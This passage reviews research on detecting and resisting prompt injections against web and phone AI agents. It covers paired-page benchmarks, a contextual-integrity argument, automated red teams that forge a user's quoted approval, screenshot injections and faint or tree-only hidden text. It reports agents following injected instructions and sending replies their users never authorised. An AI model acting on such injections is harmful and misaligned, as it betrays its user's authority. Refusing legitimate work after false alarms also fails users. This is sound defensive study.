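Fomin's probes showed that a detector can score well by recognising where a text came from. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by building 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. The researchers are from Perplexity, which makes a browser with an AI agent, and from Purdue and Rutgers universities.

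For 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live page that Perplexity's agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other injections came from an earlier version of the benchmark. The researchers kept each injection's wording but had a language model rewrite private details in the page around it. They then produced every page as HTML, simplified text in Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

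They used 29,500 pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots, and kept 9,175 pairs for testing. Let *x*⁺ be the attacked page, *x*⁻ its clean copy and *f* the detector's raw score. The training penalty for each pair is

½[CE(*x*⁺, injection) + CE(*x*⁻, harmless)] + λ softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss that Akhi used. The function softplus(*u*) = log(1 + exp(*u*)) is close to zero when *u* is well below zero and grows as *u* increases. The last term therefore rewards the detector for scoring the attacked page above its clean copy by more than the margin *m*, and λ sets the weight of this term.

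Suppose a detector gives every shopping page the same high score. The two pages in a shopping pair then score the same, and with the text detector's margin of 0.5, the softplus term is about 0.97. If the detector instead scores the attacked page 3 points higher than the clean one, the term falls to 0.08. Scoring by topic doesn't reduce the cross-entropy terms either, because a high score for both pages adds more loss on the clean page than it removes on the attacked one. The same reasoning applies to layout and writing style. Chen and colleagues don't report training a detector on unpaired pages, so it is unclear how much of BrowseSafe-Guard's performance comes from the pairing.

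### False alarms on clean pages

The researchers also tested how well fifteen general-purpose models and one model built only for classification could classify text versions of the test pages. The table shows results for accessibility trees, except in the last row. The detection rates are calculated from the published F1 scores, accuracies and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
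|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 27.6% | 87.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 71.1% | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 17.5% | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 19.1% | 89.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 13.8% | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 4.8% | 84.4 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, text | 92% | 5.8% | 93.0 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshots | 93% | 6.1% | 93.3 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the prompted models in all three text formats, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8% to 4.8% of clean pages but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages, including 18% of the clean HTML pages. A phone agent that treated refusals as flags would wrongly flag those clean pages too.

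The prompt told the models to prefer "safe" for legitimate content unless there was clear malicious intent, so the false alarms weren't caused by instructions biased towards flagging. During construction, Sonnet 5 had helped check that the control pages were clean, but under the detection prompt it flagged between 21% and 28% of them. A prompted model's false-positive rate appears to depend heavily on how the developer words the question.

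BrowseSafe-Guard did better than the other models on false positives and missed attacks combined, but it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages. The other models had only a fixed prompt and never saw the user's task. The text detector's false-positive rate ranged from 1.35% on HTML to 7.40% on Markdown, and the screenshot detector's was 6.08%. At a stricter threshold, the text detector flagged 1.24% of clean accessibility trees, but its detection rate fell from about 92% to 83%.

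The format also affected which attacks a model caught. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model, detected 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. Chen and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate for this combined rule, but it would be at least as high as the highest rate among the three formats.

These detection rates may not hold for the charger review. About 96% of the benchmark's injections are explicit in style, and only 1,361 of the 38,675 pairs are marketplace pages. The false-positive rates are only a rough guide for phones, since an app's screen is usually shorter than a full web page and has different controls. The screenshot result suggests that a small detector can work from an image alone, given enough matched training examples.

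### What the browser's traffic contained

Perplexity's agent screened the pages it read with a language-model classifier and 25 keyword patterns. Chen and colleagues collected all of the roughly 603,000 pages the classifier had flagged, along with as many as 3,000 keyword matches a day. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three language models then checked each page twice for an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and the researchers kept the page if at least four of the six checks found one. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, met this threshold.

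The 5.3% covers hundreds of thousands of keyword matches as well as the classifier's flags, so it doesn't measure the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The researchers don't say how many of the confirmed pages came from each source. Changing the daily cap on keyword matches would change the percentage even if the classifier stayed the same. The researchers also removed duplicates, so a page the agent met a thousand times counts once. The confirmed total also depends on the votes of language models, which make errors.

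If the votes were right, the classifier's precision on distinct pages was at most about 11%, meaning at least eight in nine of the distinct pages it flagged were false alarms. This limit assumes the best case for the classifier, in which every confirmed page and every duplicate came from it.

The same selection process probably makes the benchmark's attacks easier to detect. An injection from live traffic was included only if the classifier or a keyword pattern flagged its page and the models then identified it. Attacks missed at either step are absent, so the study cannot show how many injections Perplexity's agent missed.

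### Recognising an injection and resisting it

An agent that can recognise injections may still follow them, so a phone maker may still need a separate detector. Chen and colleagues gave the fifteen general-purpose models the user's task and the attacked page, then compared each model's behaviour with its earlier classification of that page. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

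The gap varied widely between models. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and Opus 5.5 did so on 15.8%, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The prompt encouraged compliance by telling the agent to complete every step without pausing for confirmation, and obeying any part of an injection counted as following it. Products that stop before a purchase should do better. Still, a high detection rate in a separate test is poor evidence that a model will ignore the same text while working on a task.

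### When the attacker revises the injection

When the researchers replayed the benchmark's injections unchanged against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, the injections achieved their full goals on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each injection after a failure, using feedback from the agent's run, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, as the charger review does, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

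The attacker also targeted one of the seven agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original attacked pages, but the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts fell only from 93.6% to 84.2%. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed. The detector helped more against an attacker with only eight attempts, whose success rate fell from 78.9% to 60.4%.

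False alarms made the agent less useful even when there was no attack. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages and replaced each with a notice that it had blocked the page. The agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

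## Can an injection be recognised from the text alone?

Most content classifiers judge a text without knowing who sent it or what the user asked for. A genuine checkout notice and a forged one can have identical wording, so these classifiers have to treat them alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether a request is an attack depends on who sent it, what the user authorised and whether its claims are true, none of which necessarily appears in the text.

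One example is an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but the same email is an attack if the sender invented the approval. A defence that stops the agent from acting on anything in an email would block the legitimate request as well as the attack.

### Contextual integrity

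Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow their framework from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum says that privacy norms govern a flow of information through five parameters: its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass).

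Suppose a user has told a phone agent to answer guests' questions, and a friend messages to ask for the address of Saturday's dinner. Changing only the sender, the information requested or the user's instruction can make the reply wrong.

| Parameter | Dinner message | Change that makes the reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An invited guest | A stranger using the guest's name |
| Recipient | The guest's private chat | A public group |
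| Subject | The user, who is hosting | A neighbour, whose address the guest also wants |
| Information type | A street address | The code for the front door |
| Transmission principle | The user told the agent to answer guests | The user asked only for a summary of new messages |

A different subject or type of information would alter the wording of the request, but the other three changes could leave it identical.

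Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the parameters to actions as well as disclosures. For an action, the transmission principle is the authority the user has delegated to the agent. Once the agent has worked out the parameters, it still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for instance whether it serves the user's interests. An attacker can therefore lie about a parameter, such as the sender, or leave the parameters alone and argue that the action is legitimate.

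### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, the researchers had a language model write 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair have the same body except for one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the user, a manager or a company policy has already authorised the user's email assistant to act. In the other, it typically says that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Both emails mention an assistant or an automated reply, and neither uses the phrases that classifiers learn to detect, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

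The researchers paired each email with each of two user instructions. In the restrictive instruction, the user asks the agent only to read, for example to summarise pending legal emails while the user is in meetings. In the permissive one, the user asks it to review the emails and confirm receipt. The agent should send nothing under the restrictive instruction and reply under the permissive one, whichever clause the email contains.

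Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard then scored the emails without seeing either instruction. Neither version was much better than guessing at distinguishing neutral emails from those that claimed authority. The original had an AUROC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

But neither detector was built for this task. Prompt Guard 2 looks for open attempts to override earlier instructions, and these emails contain none. The original version has a broader target. The sample code in Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes its score for outside content as the probability of any embedded instruction, "malicious or benign". Both emails in a pair refer to a reply from the assistant, so there is little reason to expect such a detector to score them differently. Meta also acknowledges that whether an input is malicious can depend on how an application uses it.

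The labels also limit the result, because they record only which clause an email contains, not whether its claim is true or whether a reply would be wrong. The experiment shows that an operator can't rely on Prompt Guard to catch false claims of approval, but it doesn't rule out that another classifier could recognise them, since the distinguishing clause is in the text. A classifier trained on these pairs might well learn to find that clause, but it would then flag genuine approvals along with false ones.

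*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer demonstration using skills, which are files of instructions that users install to extend an agent. One skill for editing presentations tells the agent to back up each changed file to an outside server. The researchers gave the agent either a company policy that approves these backups or one that forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. The skill file is identical in both cases, but following the instruction is correct under the first policy and a security failure under the second. A classifier that read only the file would therefore be wrong in one case. Schmotz and colleagues wrote 41 such instructions, each with both kinds of policy.

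### Training a model to ignore outside instructions

Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist injections. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's request and outside content in separately marked parts of the input. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the outside content names the dish, an omelette, but also contains a question about the origins of yoga. The model learns to prefer giving the recipe over answering the yoga question. On AgentDojo, the method reduced the attack success rate of a Llama model from 14.7% to 1.9%, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks rose from 59.8% to 84.5%.

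In that training, the right response to an instruction in outside content is always to ignore it, but that is not always right in real tasks. For example, one AgentDojo user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly, so the agent has to let the notice affect what it does.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their paired emails to the trained model and to the Llama model it came from. The system prompt allowed the agent to send email when appropriate, for instance when the user had authorised it. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

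| User's instruction | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Restrictive | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Permissive | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Permissive | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The model trained for security sent far more unauthorised replies. The researchers suggest that its training may have suppressed responses only to familiar attack patterns, or may have been based on the assumption that outside content should never lead to action, which conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes permits it. They did not test either explanation.

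False claims of authority account for little of this failure. Under the restrictive instruction, they raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points in each model. Most of the unauthorised replies went to neutral emails, so the failure was mainly that the models went beyond a request for a summary. That request didn't expressly forbid replying, so some of these replies look more like excessive helpfulness than successful attacks.

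A second test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge. Neither model sent any email in response. When told to flag suspicious content in their summaries, the Llama model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A phone agent that switched to SecAlign, the trained model, would therefore warn its user about fewer attacks, even though both models resisted them.

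### Forging the user's approval

The paired emails were written in advance. Under a restrictive instruction, they led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 sampled scenarios (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then set up an automated red team, a model that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The attacker wrote an email, another model judged how the agent had interpreted it, and the attacker used that feedback to revise the email. With three independent runs of up to 15 attempts each, the attacker obtained an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios.

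The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. In one scenario, the user had asked for a summary of messages about staff training. When an email said that a colleague had approved automatic replies, the agent refused to act on the claim and warned the user about it. When the approval appeared in a forged message from the user, the agent offered to reply but waited. A vaguer forged approval failed because the agent decided it didn't cover a formal audit record. The next version described the type of request more specifically, and the agent sent the reply.

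The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3% of scenarios against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also told the attacker not to invent approvals and to rely on arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It had a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rule, so the researchers treat that figure as exploratory.

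No detector screened these emails, so the 96.7% figure does not measure how often attacks evade detection. The attacker also had the agent's system prompt and plenty of feedback. But the test shows that a capable model can mistake a stranger's forgery for its user's own words. The model could not tell from the email alone whether the user had written the quoted message. Checking the user's sent mail could have cast doubt on it.

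### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use cases like this to argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Applied to a detector, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker can make a false claim look exactly like a true one.
2. The detector cannot check the claim.
3. Any fixed rule therefore lets some attacks through or blocks some legitimate requests.

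An appendix states the argument formally. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which an action is appropriate and *w*⁻ one in which an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is wrong. The agent makes the same observation *o* in both, where *o* includes its history, its memory and the results of any checks. Let *p* be the probability that it acts after observing *o*. It then makes an error with probability *p* in *w*⁻, by carrying out the attack, and with probability 1 − *p* in *w*⁺, by blocking a proper request. Since

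*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

at least one of the two error probabilities is ½ or more. An agent that acts on 20% of such requests falls for 20% of the attacks and blocks 80% of the legitimate requests that look the same. Changing *p* only exchanges one error for the other.

The proof is sound but conditional. As the researchers point out, it doesn't show that an indistinguishable pair exists in any particular product. It also doesn't show how often a user would meet one. The researchers predict that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and the "always" in the paper's title depends on it.

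### Can a false claim look exactly like a true one?

An injection in plain text can often pass for a genuine request, since a genuine request may be short and ordinary. A real sender might know details that an attacker doesn't, such as an order number, but the red-team attacker could invent them and the agent had nothing to check them against. A display name is also weak evidence. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker impersonated an agent's owner across different channels by changing a display name.

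Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, reach a related limit by asking how well a model can recover where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look in the model's internal representation. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are indistinguishable. Any overlap leaves some error. The result rules out a perfect guarantee from the model alone, but a small overlap would leave only a small error. It also doesn't apply to a system that keeps trusted and untrusted content apart by other means.

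The premise matters less when the sender could not have the necessary authority. A reviewer has no right to change a customer's delivery address, even if the review is honest. A system that can identify the hostile charger text as a review can reject the instruction without checking whether any of the text is true.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) built a check based on this principle in *Standing, Not Truth*. Their attack contains no instruction, so it falls outside the usual definition of injection. A coding agent must choose between two software packages, and one publisher falsely claims in its package description that the rival package is no longer maintained. With no defence, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 test pairs. Adding a valid digital signature lowered this only to 69, because the signature confirmed who had published the package, not what that publisher was entitled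 to say. Labelling each description as its publisher's own statement left the figure at 72.

The check tests whether the speaker has standing, meaning the right to make claims about a given subject. Publishers may describe their own packages but may not declare a competitor's package discontinued. Using the check to choose which entries to alter stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Deleting flagged sentences from all entries instead changed 0.9% of honest choices on one agent and 2.6% on another. The check cannot stop publishers from lying about their own products.

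A shopping app could support a similar check on a phone, since it records which account wrote each listing and review. But the app would have to pass that information to the agent in a reliable form. Otherwise the agent would have to infer authorship from what appears on the screen.

### What can a system check?

The second premise is true of a classifier that receives only the text. Other systems can use evidence from outside the text, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that further checks can distinguish two otherwise identical situations.

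The user's request is the easiest evidence to obtain. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, give it to a detector that judges one sentence at a time. An encoder φ turns text into a list of numbers. For a sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s*, retrieved for a request *q*, the detector uses φ(*s*ⱼ) together with

φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s* without *s*ⱼ).

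The difference captures how the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. This detector reduced attacks, preserved more of the agent's usefulness, or both, compared with existing defences on agent benchmarks. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also compares content with the intended task, and separates instructions that fit the task from those that conflict with it. That would help with harmless screens that contain many instructions.

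For the restrictive emails, the user's request is enough to show that a reply exceeds the task, whatever the email contains, because the user wanted a summary. A system can freeze the user's goal, as CORA does, so that later content cannot change it, but the agent may then refuse an action the user would have welcomed. And if the user has said only "deal with my messages", the detector has little to compare a reply with.

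Past interactions can clarify a vague request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models on 300 scenarios in which the user delegated some work and a colleague later asked for something beyond it. After the models had seen legitimate requests from that colleague, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of the improper requests, down from 29.9%. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Proper requests still succeeded more than 90% of the time. But an attacker who can influence the early interactions could teach the agent the wrong limits.

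A clear statement of limits from the user can help even more. In another test, an email thread contained one authorised request and one unauthorised request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. However, users have to foresee which limits will matter.

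Looking up a claimed approval addresses forgery more directly. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept that ties an approval to a particular person, request and policy, so an attacker cannot reuse it for a different action. Checking that the approval is still current requires a separate, up-to-date record. The scheme also needs the person giving approval to take part, and ordinary messages, such as a friend's question about dinner, won't come with a cryptographic proof.

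Verifying the source of a claim is not enough to authorise an action. *ContextLure* (2026) makes this point in a study of attacks that reuse material from a user's harmless past conversations, and recommends checking each consequential action against a separate record of permissions. The result of a check also has to reach the component that makes the decision. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines how agents can pass on a claim without the warning that it is unverified, which changes a later monitor's decision.

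### Asking the user

The user is often the best source of evidence about what they approved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares filtering sophisticated injections to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore tries to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a safeguard either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or stops the transfer.

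This works well for a forged approval, since users generally know whether they gave it. It works less well for a claim about someone else, such as a courier's report that an address is incomplete, which the user may also be unable to check. The confirmation screen also has to show the right evidence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that when people inspect a source before approving, the check depends on whether the interface shows what the agent received.

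Frequent questions also leave users with some of the work they wanted to delegate. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid giving the agent broad instructions to handle their email. Both precautions reduce risk but make the agent less convenient.

Attackers can also exploit a strict rule that refuses any request resting on an unverified claim. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies planted warnings that make an agent refuse legitimate work, and proposes that the agent verify a warning before giving up on the task. On a phone, a false fraud alert in a seller's message could stop a purchase in the same way, so verification is useful before a refusal as well as before an action.

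### Missing evidence and missing training

More training data can help a classifier recognise injections only when the text contains evidence that the classifier has not learned to use. For example, Akhi's classifier caught far more encoded instructions once its training data included some.

Suppose a phone receives 100 identically worded messages asking for the user's address, 90 from friends and 10 from impostors. A fixed rule that sees only the words must either pass all of them, missing 10 attacks, or flag all of them, raising 90 false alarms. Training on more copies of the message would not help the rule separate the two groups, because the wording is the same in both. If the phone also checks each sender's number against the user's contacts, it might flag nine of the impostors and five friends who have changed their numbers. It would then miss one attack and raise five false alarms.

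Some failures involve both problems. In Biswas's test, Prompt Guard 2 missed most instructions to change a model's output. Further training might help a detector find such instructions in a document. But a user who asked for help following a document's formatting rules might want the agent to obey them, and that would be clear only from the user's request.

A developer can estimate whether a detector's errors come mostly from insufficient training or missing context by having people label a sample of the texts it misclassified, first from the text alone and then with the sender and the user's request. If people can label the texts correctly from the text alone, more training examples may be worth collecting. If they succeed only with the extra information, the detector needs that information too.

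## What makes a phone screen hard to inspect?

In a screenshot, a customer's review of a charger and the shop's own delivery notice are parts of one image. The detector has to infer from position, typeface and wording which parts came from the shop and which from the customer, who can word the review to read like a notice from the shop.

Phone text is also often short, so a classifier has little evidence to tell a five-word injection from a five-word chat message. Many screens show private information, so developers can't freely collect real ones for training. The check has to finish before the agent's next tap. It can run on the device, where memory is limited, or on a server, which requires sending the user's screens there.

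### Injections that fit the screen

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *MIRAGE* how much an attacker can achieve through ordinary user content. The attacker can write a comment, review, message or profile but cannot alter the app, the agent or Android. The researchers collected 96 clean screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp, Spotify and TikTok, and built a three-stage program to turn the screenshots into attacks.

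The first stage looks for places where a stranger could write. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes regions, and text-recognition software (OCR) fits each region more tightly around its words. The second stage creates a harmless goal for the user, such as opening a particular review, and writes an injection to suit the app, the region and the action the attacker wants. A reviewing model rejects drafts that read like obvious commands, and an image editor draws the accepted text into the screenshot in the app's own style. The last stage discards badly drawn images and balances the set across eleven attacker goals, such as making the agent follow an account or wait.

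This produced 1,111 attacked screenshots. Five vision-language models were given each screenshot with the user's goal and asked for the next action. GPT-4o-mini chose the attacker's action most often, on 30.2% of the screenshots, and Qwen3-VL-32B least often, on 23.0%. The attack success rate varied more by app than by model, averaging 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok. It varied most by the attacker's goal. GPT-4o-mini followed 88% of the injections meant to make it wait, but attempts to trigger a long press, a back gesture or typed text rarely worked on any model.

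Some of these successes may not have been caused by the injection. The program chose goals that at least three regions of the screen could plausibly satisfy, including the regions open to attack, so an agent could tap the injected comment just because it looked like a reasonable place to tap. Guo and colleagues didn't run the agents on the clean screenshots, so the size of this effect is unknown. This explanation is less likely when an agent suddenly waits or swipes. All five models are also older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and each test stopped after one action, while changing a delivery address would take several.

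### Filtering by appearance

Guo and colleagues found no clear link between how realistic a screenshot looked and how many agents it fooled, which limits one possible defence, looking for text that seems out of place. They had a language model rate the realism of a sample of screenshots and compared each rating with the share of the five agents that the screenshot fooled. The rank correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Screenshots that fooled at least three agents had the same average rating, 4.29 out of 5, as those that fooled one or none.

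If an attack's realism and effectiveness are uncorrelated, a filter that removes the least realistic 40% leaves 60% that work as well as the average attack did before. It would leave only weak attacks if the crude fakes were the most effective. Attackers can also make an injection look more realistic without making it less effective. But the lack of correlation alone doesn't show that a filter must fail, because a good enough filter could catch every attack. The measurement is also rough. The realism ratings clustered near the top of the scale and agreed only weakly with those of human raters, and both problems tend to hide a real correlation.

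The researchers also tried such a filter, asking a small vision-language model whether each screenshot was an authentic, unmodified interface. It flagged 58.7% of the attacks but also 36.5% of the clean screens. On Spotify it flagged 74% of the attacks and 70% of the clean screens, so it barely distinguished between them. On Amazon it flagged no clean screens but caught only 44% of the attacks. Raising the required confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 reduced the overall rates to 47.2% and 33.3%, so the filter missed more attacks and still flagged a third of the clean screens.

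Even 58.7% is probably too optimistic for a real attack. The model was prompted to look for mismatched fonts, poor alignment and leftover fragments of letters, which an image editor can leave behind. When a stranger posts a review, the app draws the text exactly as it draws every other review, without leaving any of these traces.

### Detecting injections from images

A detector can also read the words in the image and judge their meaning. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on screenshots from seven shopping, travel and food apps, using injections meant to steer the agent towards a particular product or hotel. A detector based on Qwen3-VL-32B caught 97.0% of the injections that told the agent to disregard its context, and it flagged no clean screens. It caught only 18.2% of the plainer injections that lacked such phrases. The plainer injections were weaker attacks, but in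 one set-up they still steered the agent's choice in 30.1% of trials, compared with 42.8% for those that told it to disregard its context.

The other image tests come from web agents. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; benchmark first released in 2025) compares image detectors that, unlike BrowseSafe-Guard, had no training on web-agent attacks. The benchmark has 2,022 attacked images and 948 clean ones. The best single detector was GPT-4o, prompted to say whether the image contained an injection. Another test combined five detectors and flagged an image if any one of them did.

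Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, used the same benchmark to test a much cheaper method with two signals. The first is how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image. At each pixel, the gradient ∇*x* measures how abruptly the brightness changes, and the signal is the variance of its size:

φ(*x*) = E[‖∇*x*‖²] − (E[‖∇*x*‖])².

A busy page full of photos and text has a high φ. Du and colleagues observed that attacked images were often smoother, so SnapGuard treats a low φ as suspicious. In their examples, the threshold was 4,450; two clean images scored about 17,000, and two attacked ones scored 457 and 2,672.

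For the second signal, SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot twice, once unaltered and once with near-white areas inverted to bring out faint text. It then searches the extracted text for patterns such as requests for credentials or invitations to follow a link.

The table shows how often the three approaches flagged each kind of image. The first two columns of results come from Liu and colleagues and the last from Du and colleagues.

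| Image | GPT-4o | Five detectors combined | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile forum posts (WASP) | 92.9% | 100% | 71% |
| Hostile pop-ups, emails and messages (VPI) | 93.8% | 95.2% | 81–82% |
| Added page elements (EIA) | 77.6% | 84.1% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 75.5% | 84.7% | 70% |
| Altered product photos (VWA-adv) | 3.0% | 28.9% | 75% |
| Pages showing those photos | 0% | 12.0% | 13% |
| Pages with altered pixels (WebInject) | 0% | 12.8% | 53% |
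| Clean screenshots | 0.3% | 16.8% | 14% |

GPT-4o was good at detecting attacks that put visible words on the page, but it failed to detect those that didn't. WebInject makes tiny changes to a page's pixels, calculated to push the agent's model towards a chosen action, so there is no instruction to read. The attacker needs control of the website and a copy of the model's weights, so this attack is unlikely to be used against a commercial phone assistant. Altered product photos are easier to deliver, because any seller can upload them.

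Screenshots can also reveal attacks that are hard to detect from text alone. The text detectors caught at most 1.4% of the pop-up attacks, while GPT-4o caught three-quarters of them from the image. Liu and colleagues attribute this to pop-ups changing a page's layout. The charger review doesn't change the layout, so a screenshot probably won't give a phone agent the same advantage there.

SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.50 seconds for GPT-4o, and needed no graphics processor. OCR accounted for 98.8% of SnapGuard's time. Its F1 score was 0.75 against 0.71 for GPT-4o, but the test contained more than twice as many attacked images as clean ones, so false alarms had little effect on the score. SnapGuard's 14% false alarm rate on clean screenshots would matter far more on a phone, where nearly every screen is harmless. The smoothness signal may also work poorly on phones,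 since a settings menu or a new chat is mostly blank. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard's robustness by adding random noise, which doesn't show how well it would handle an attacker who deliberately adds texture to the image.

A detector could recover some of the lost information about authorship by cutting the screen into regions and judging each comment separately. But every region is another opportunity for a false alarm. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the combined text detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless comments, and a page had 6.717 comments on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless page is

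1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%.

### When the views disagree

The accessibility tree, the screenshot and the user's own view of the display can each contain text that another lacks. Deivasigamani and colleagues built an app that showed harmless text on the screen and placed an instruction only in the tree. The hidden instruction succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen on MobileRun, and in 80% and 40% on Mobile-Use. The app's developer controls this text, so the attack requires a hostile or altered app, unlike an injection placed in a review.

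A screenshot can contain things that people don't see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied text too faint to notice and text in parts of the screenshot that the phone's rounded corners or camera cutout hide. Each of six vision-language models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness tested. The text was a harmless sentence, so these trials measured whether the models could read it, not whether they would obey hidden instructions. Drawing the text over other apps requires an installed app with the overlay permission.

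In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents act on such content. They added misleading cues and a decoy button to 13 open-source apps, then ran 546 tasks on five agent frameworks. The cues stayed the same whatever the user asked for. Agents tapped the decoy in 67.2% of cases on average. Most of the frameworks read the tree, but AppAgent, which uses only screenshots, still tapped it in 56% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task.

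The researchers then checked whether people would notice the faint text, and none of the 195 participants did unprompted. Of the 186 who viewed screenshots, 37.1% still couldn't see it after learning where to look. Someone supervising the agent live, as Google advises, might see it tap an odd button but would be unlikely to see why.

### Would comparing the views help?

Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest checking the tree against the screenshot and flagging text that appears only in the tree. They haven't tested this, but it should expose an instruction like the one in their app. Giving the agent both views without making it compare them is not enough. When MobileRun received screenshots as well as the tree, the hidden instruction succeeded in all ten trials with Gemma and six of ten with Qwen, compared with nine and seven without screenshots.

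The same check would miss faint text, because that text is in the screenshot. Finding it requires an estimate of what a person can see, such as a minimum contrast between letters and background. Zhang and colleagues propose increasing the contrast before the model reads the image, which they describe as partial protection. They see no straightforward software fix for the areas behind corners and cutouts, although an agent could mask the corners.

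Li and colleagues suggest the opposite, blurring or compressing the image until faint text disappears, but warn that this could also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues' results give another reason for caution, though most of their injections were visible. Adding noise to screenshots lowered the attack success rate from 52.2% to 41.3% in one set-up but raised it from 45.8% to 60.0% in another. The researchers think the noise can obscure prices and ratings as well as the injection, so the agent relies more on whatever still stands out.

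Many harmless apps would fail a strict comparison of the accessibility tree with the screenshot. A basket icon may have the label "Basket, three items" in the tree and no words on the screen. Such labels exist for blind users, so the apps that serve them best would raise the most alarms. Photographed menus and memes have the opposite mismatch, because their words are in the screenshot but often not in the tree. Games and maps tend to draw their own interfaces and may put almost nothing in the tree. A check for low-contrast text would also flag harmless items, such as greyed-out buttons and the pale hints inside empty text boxes.

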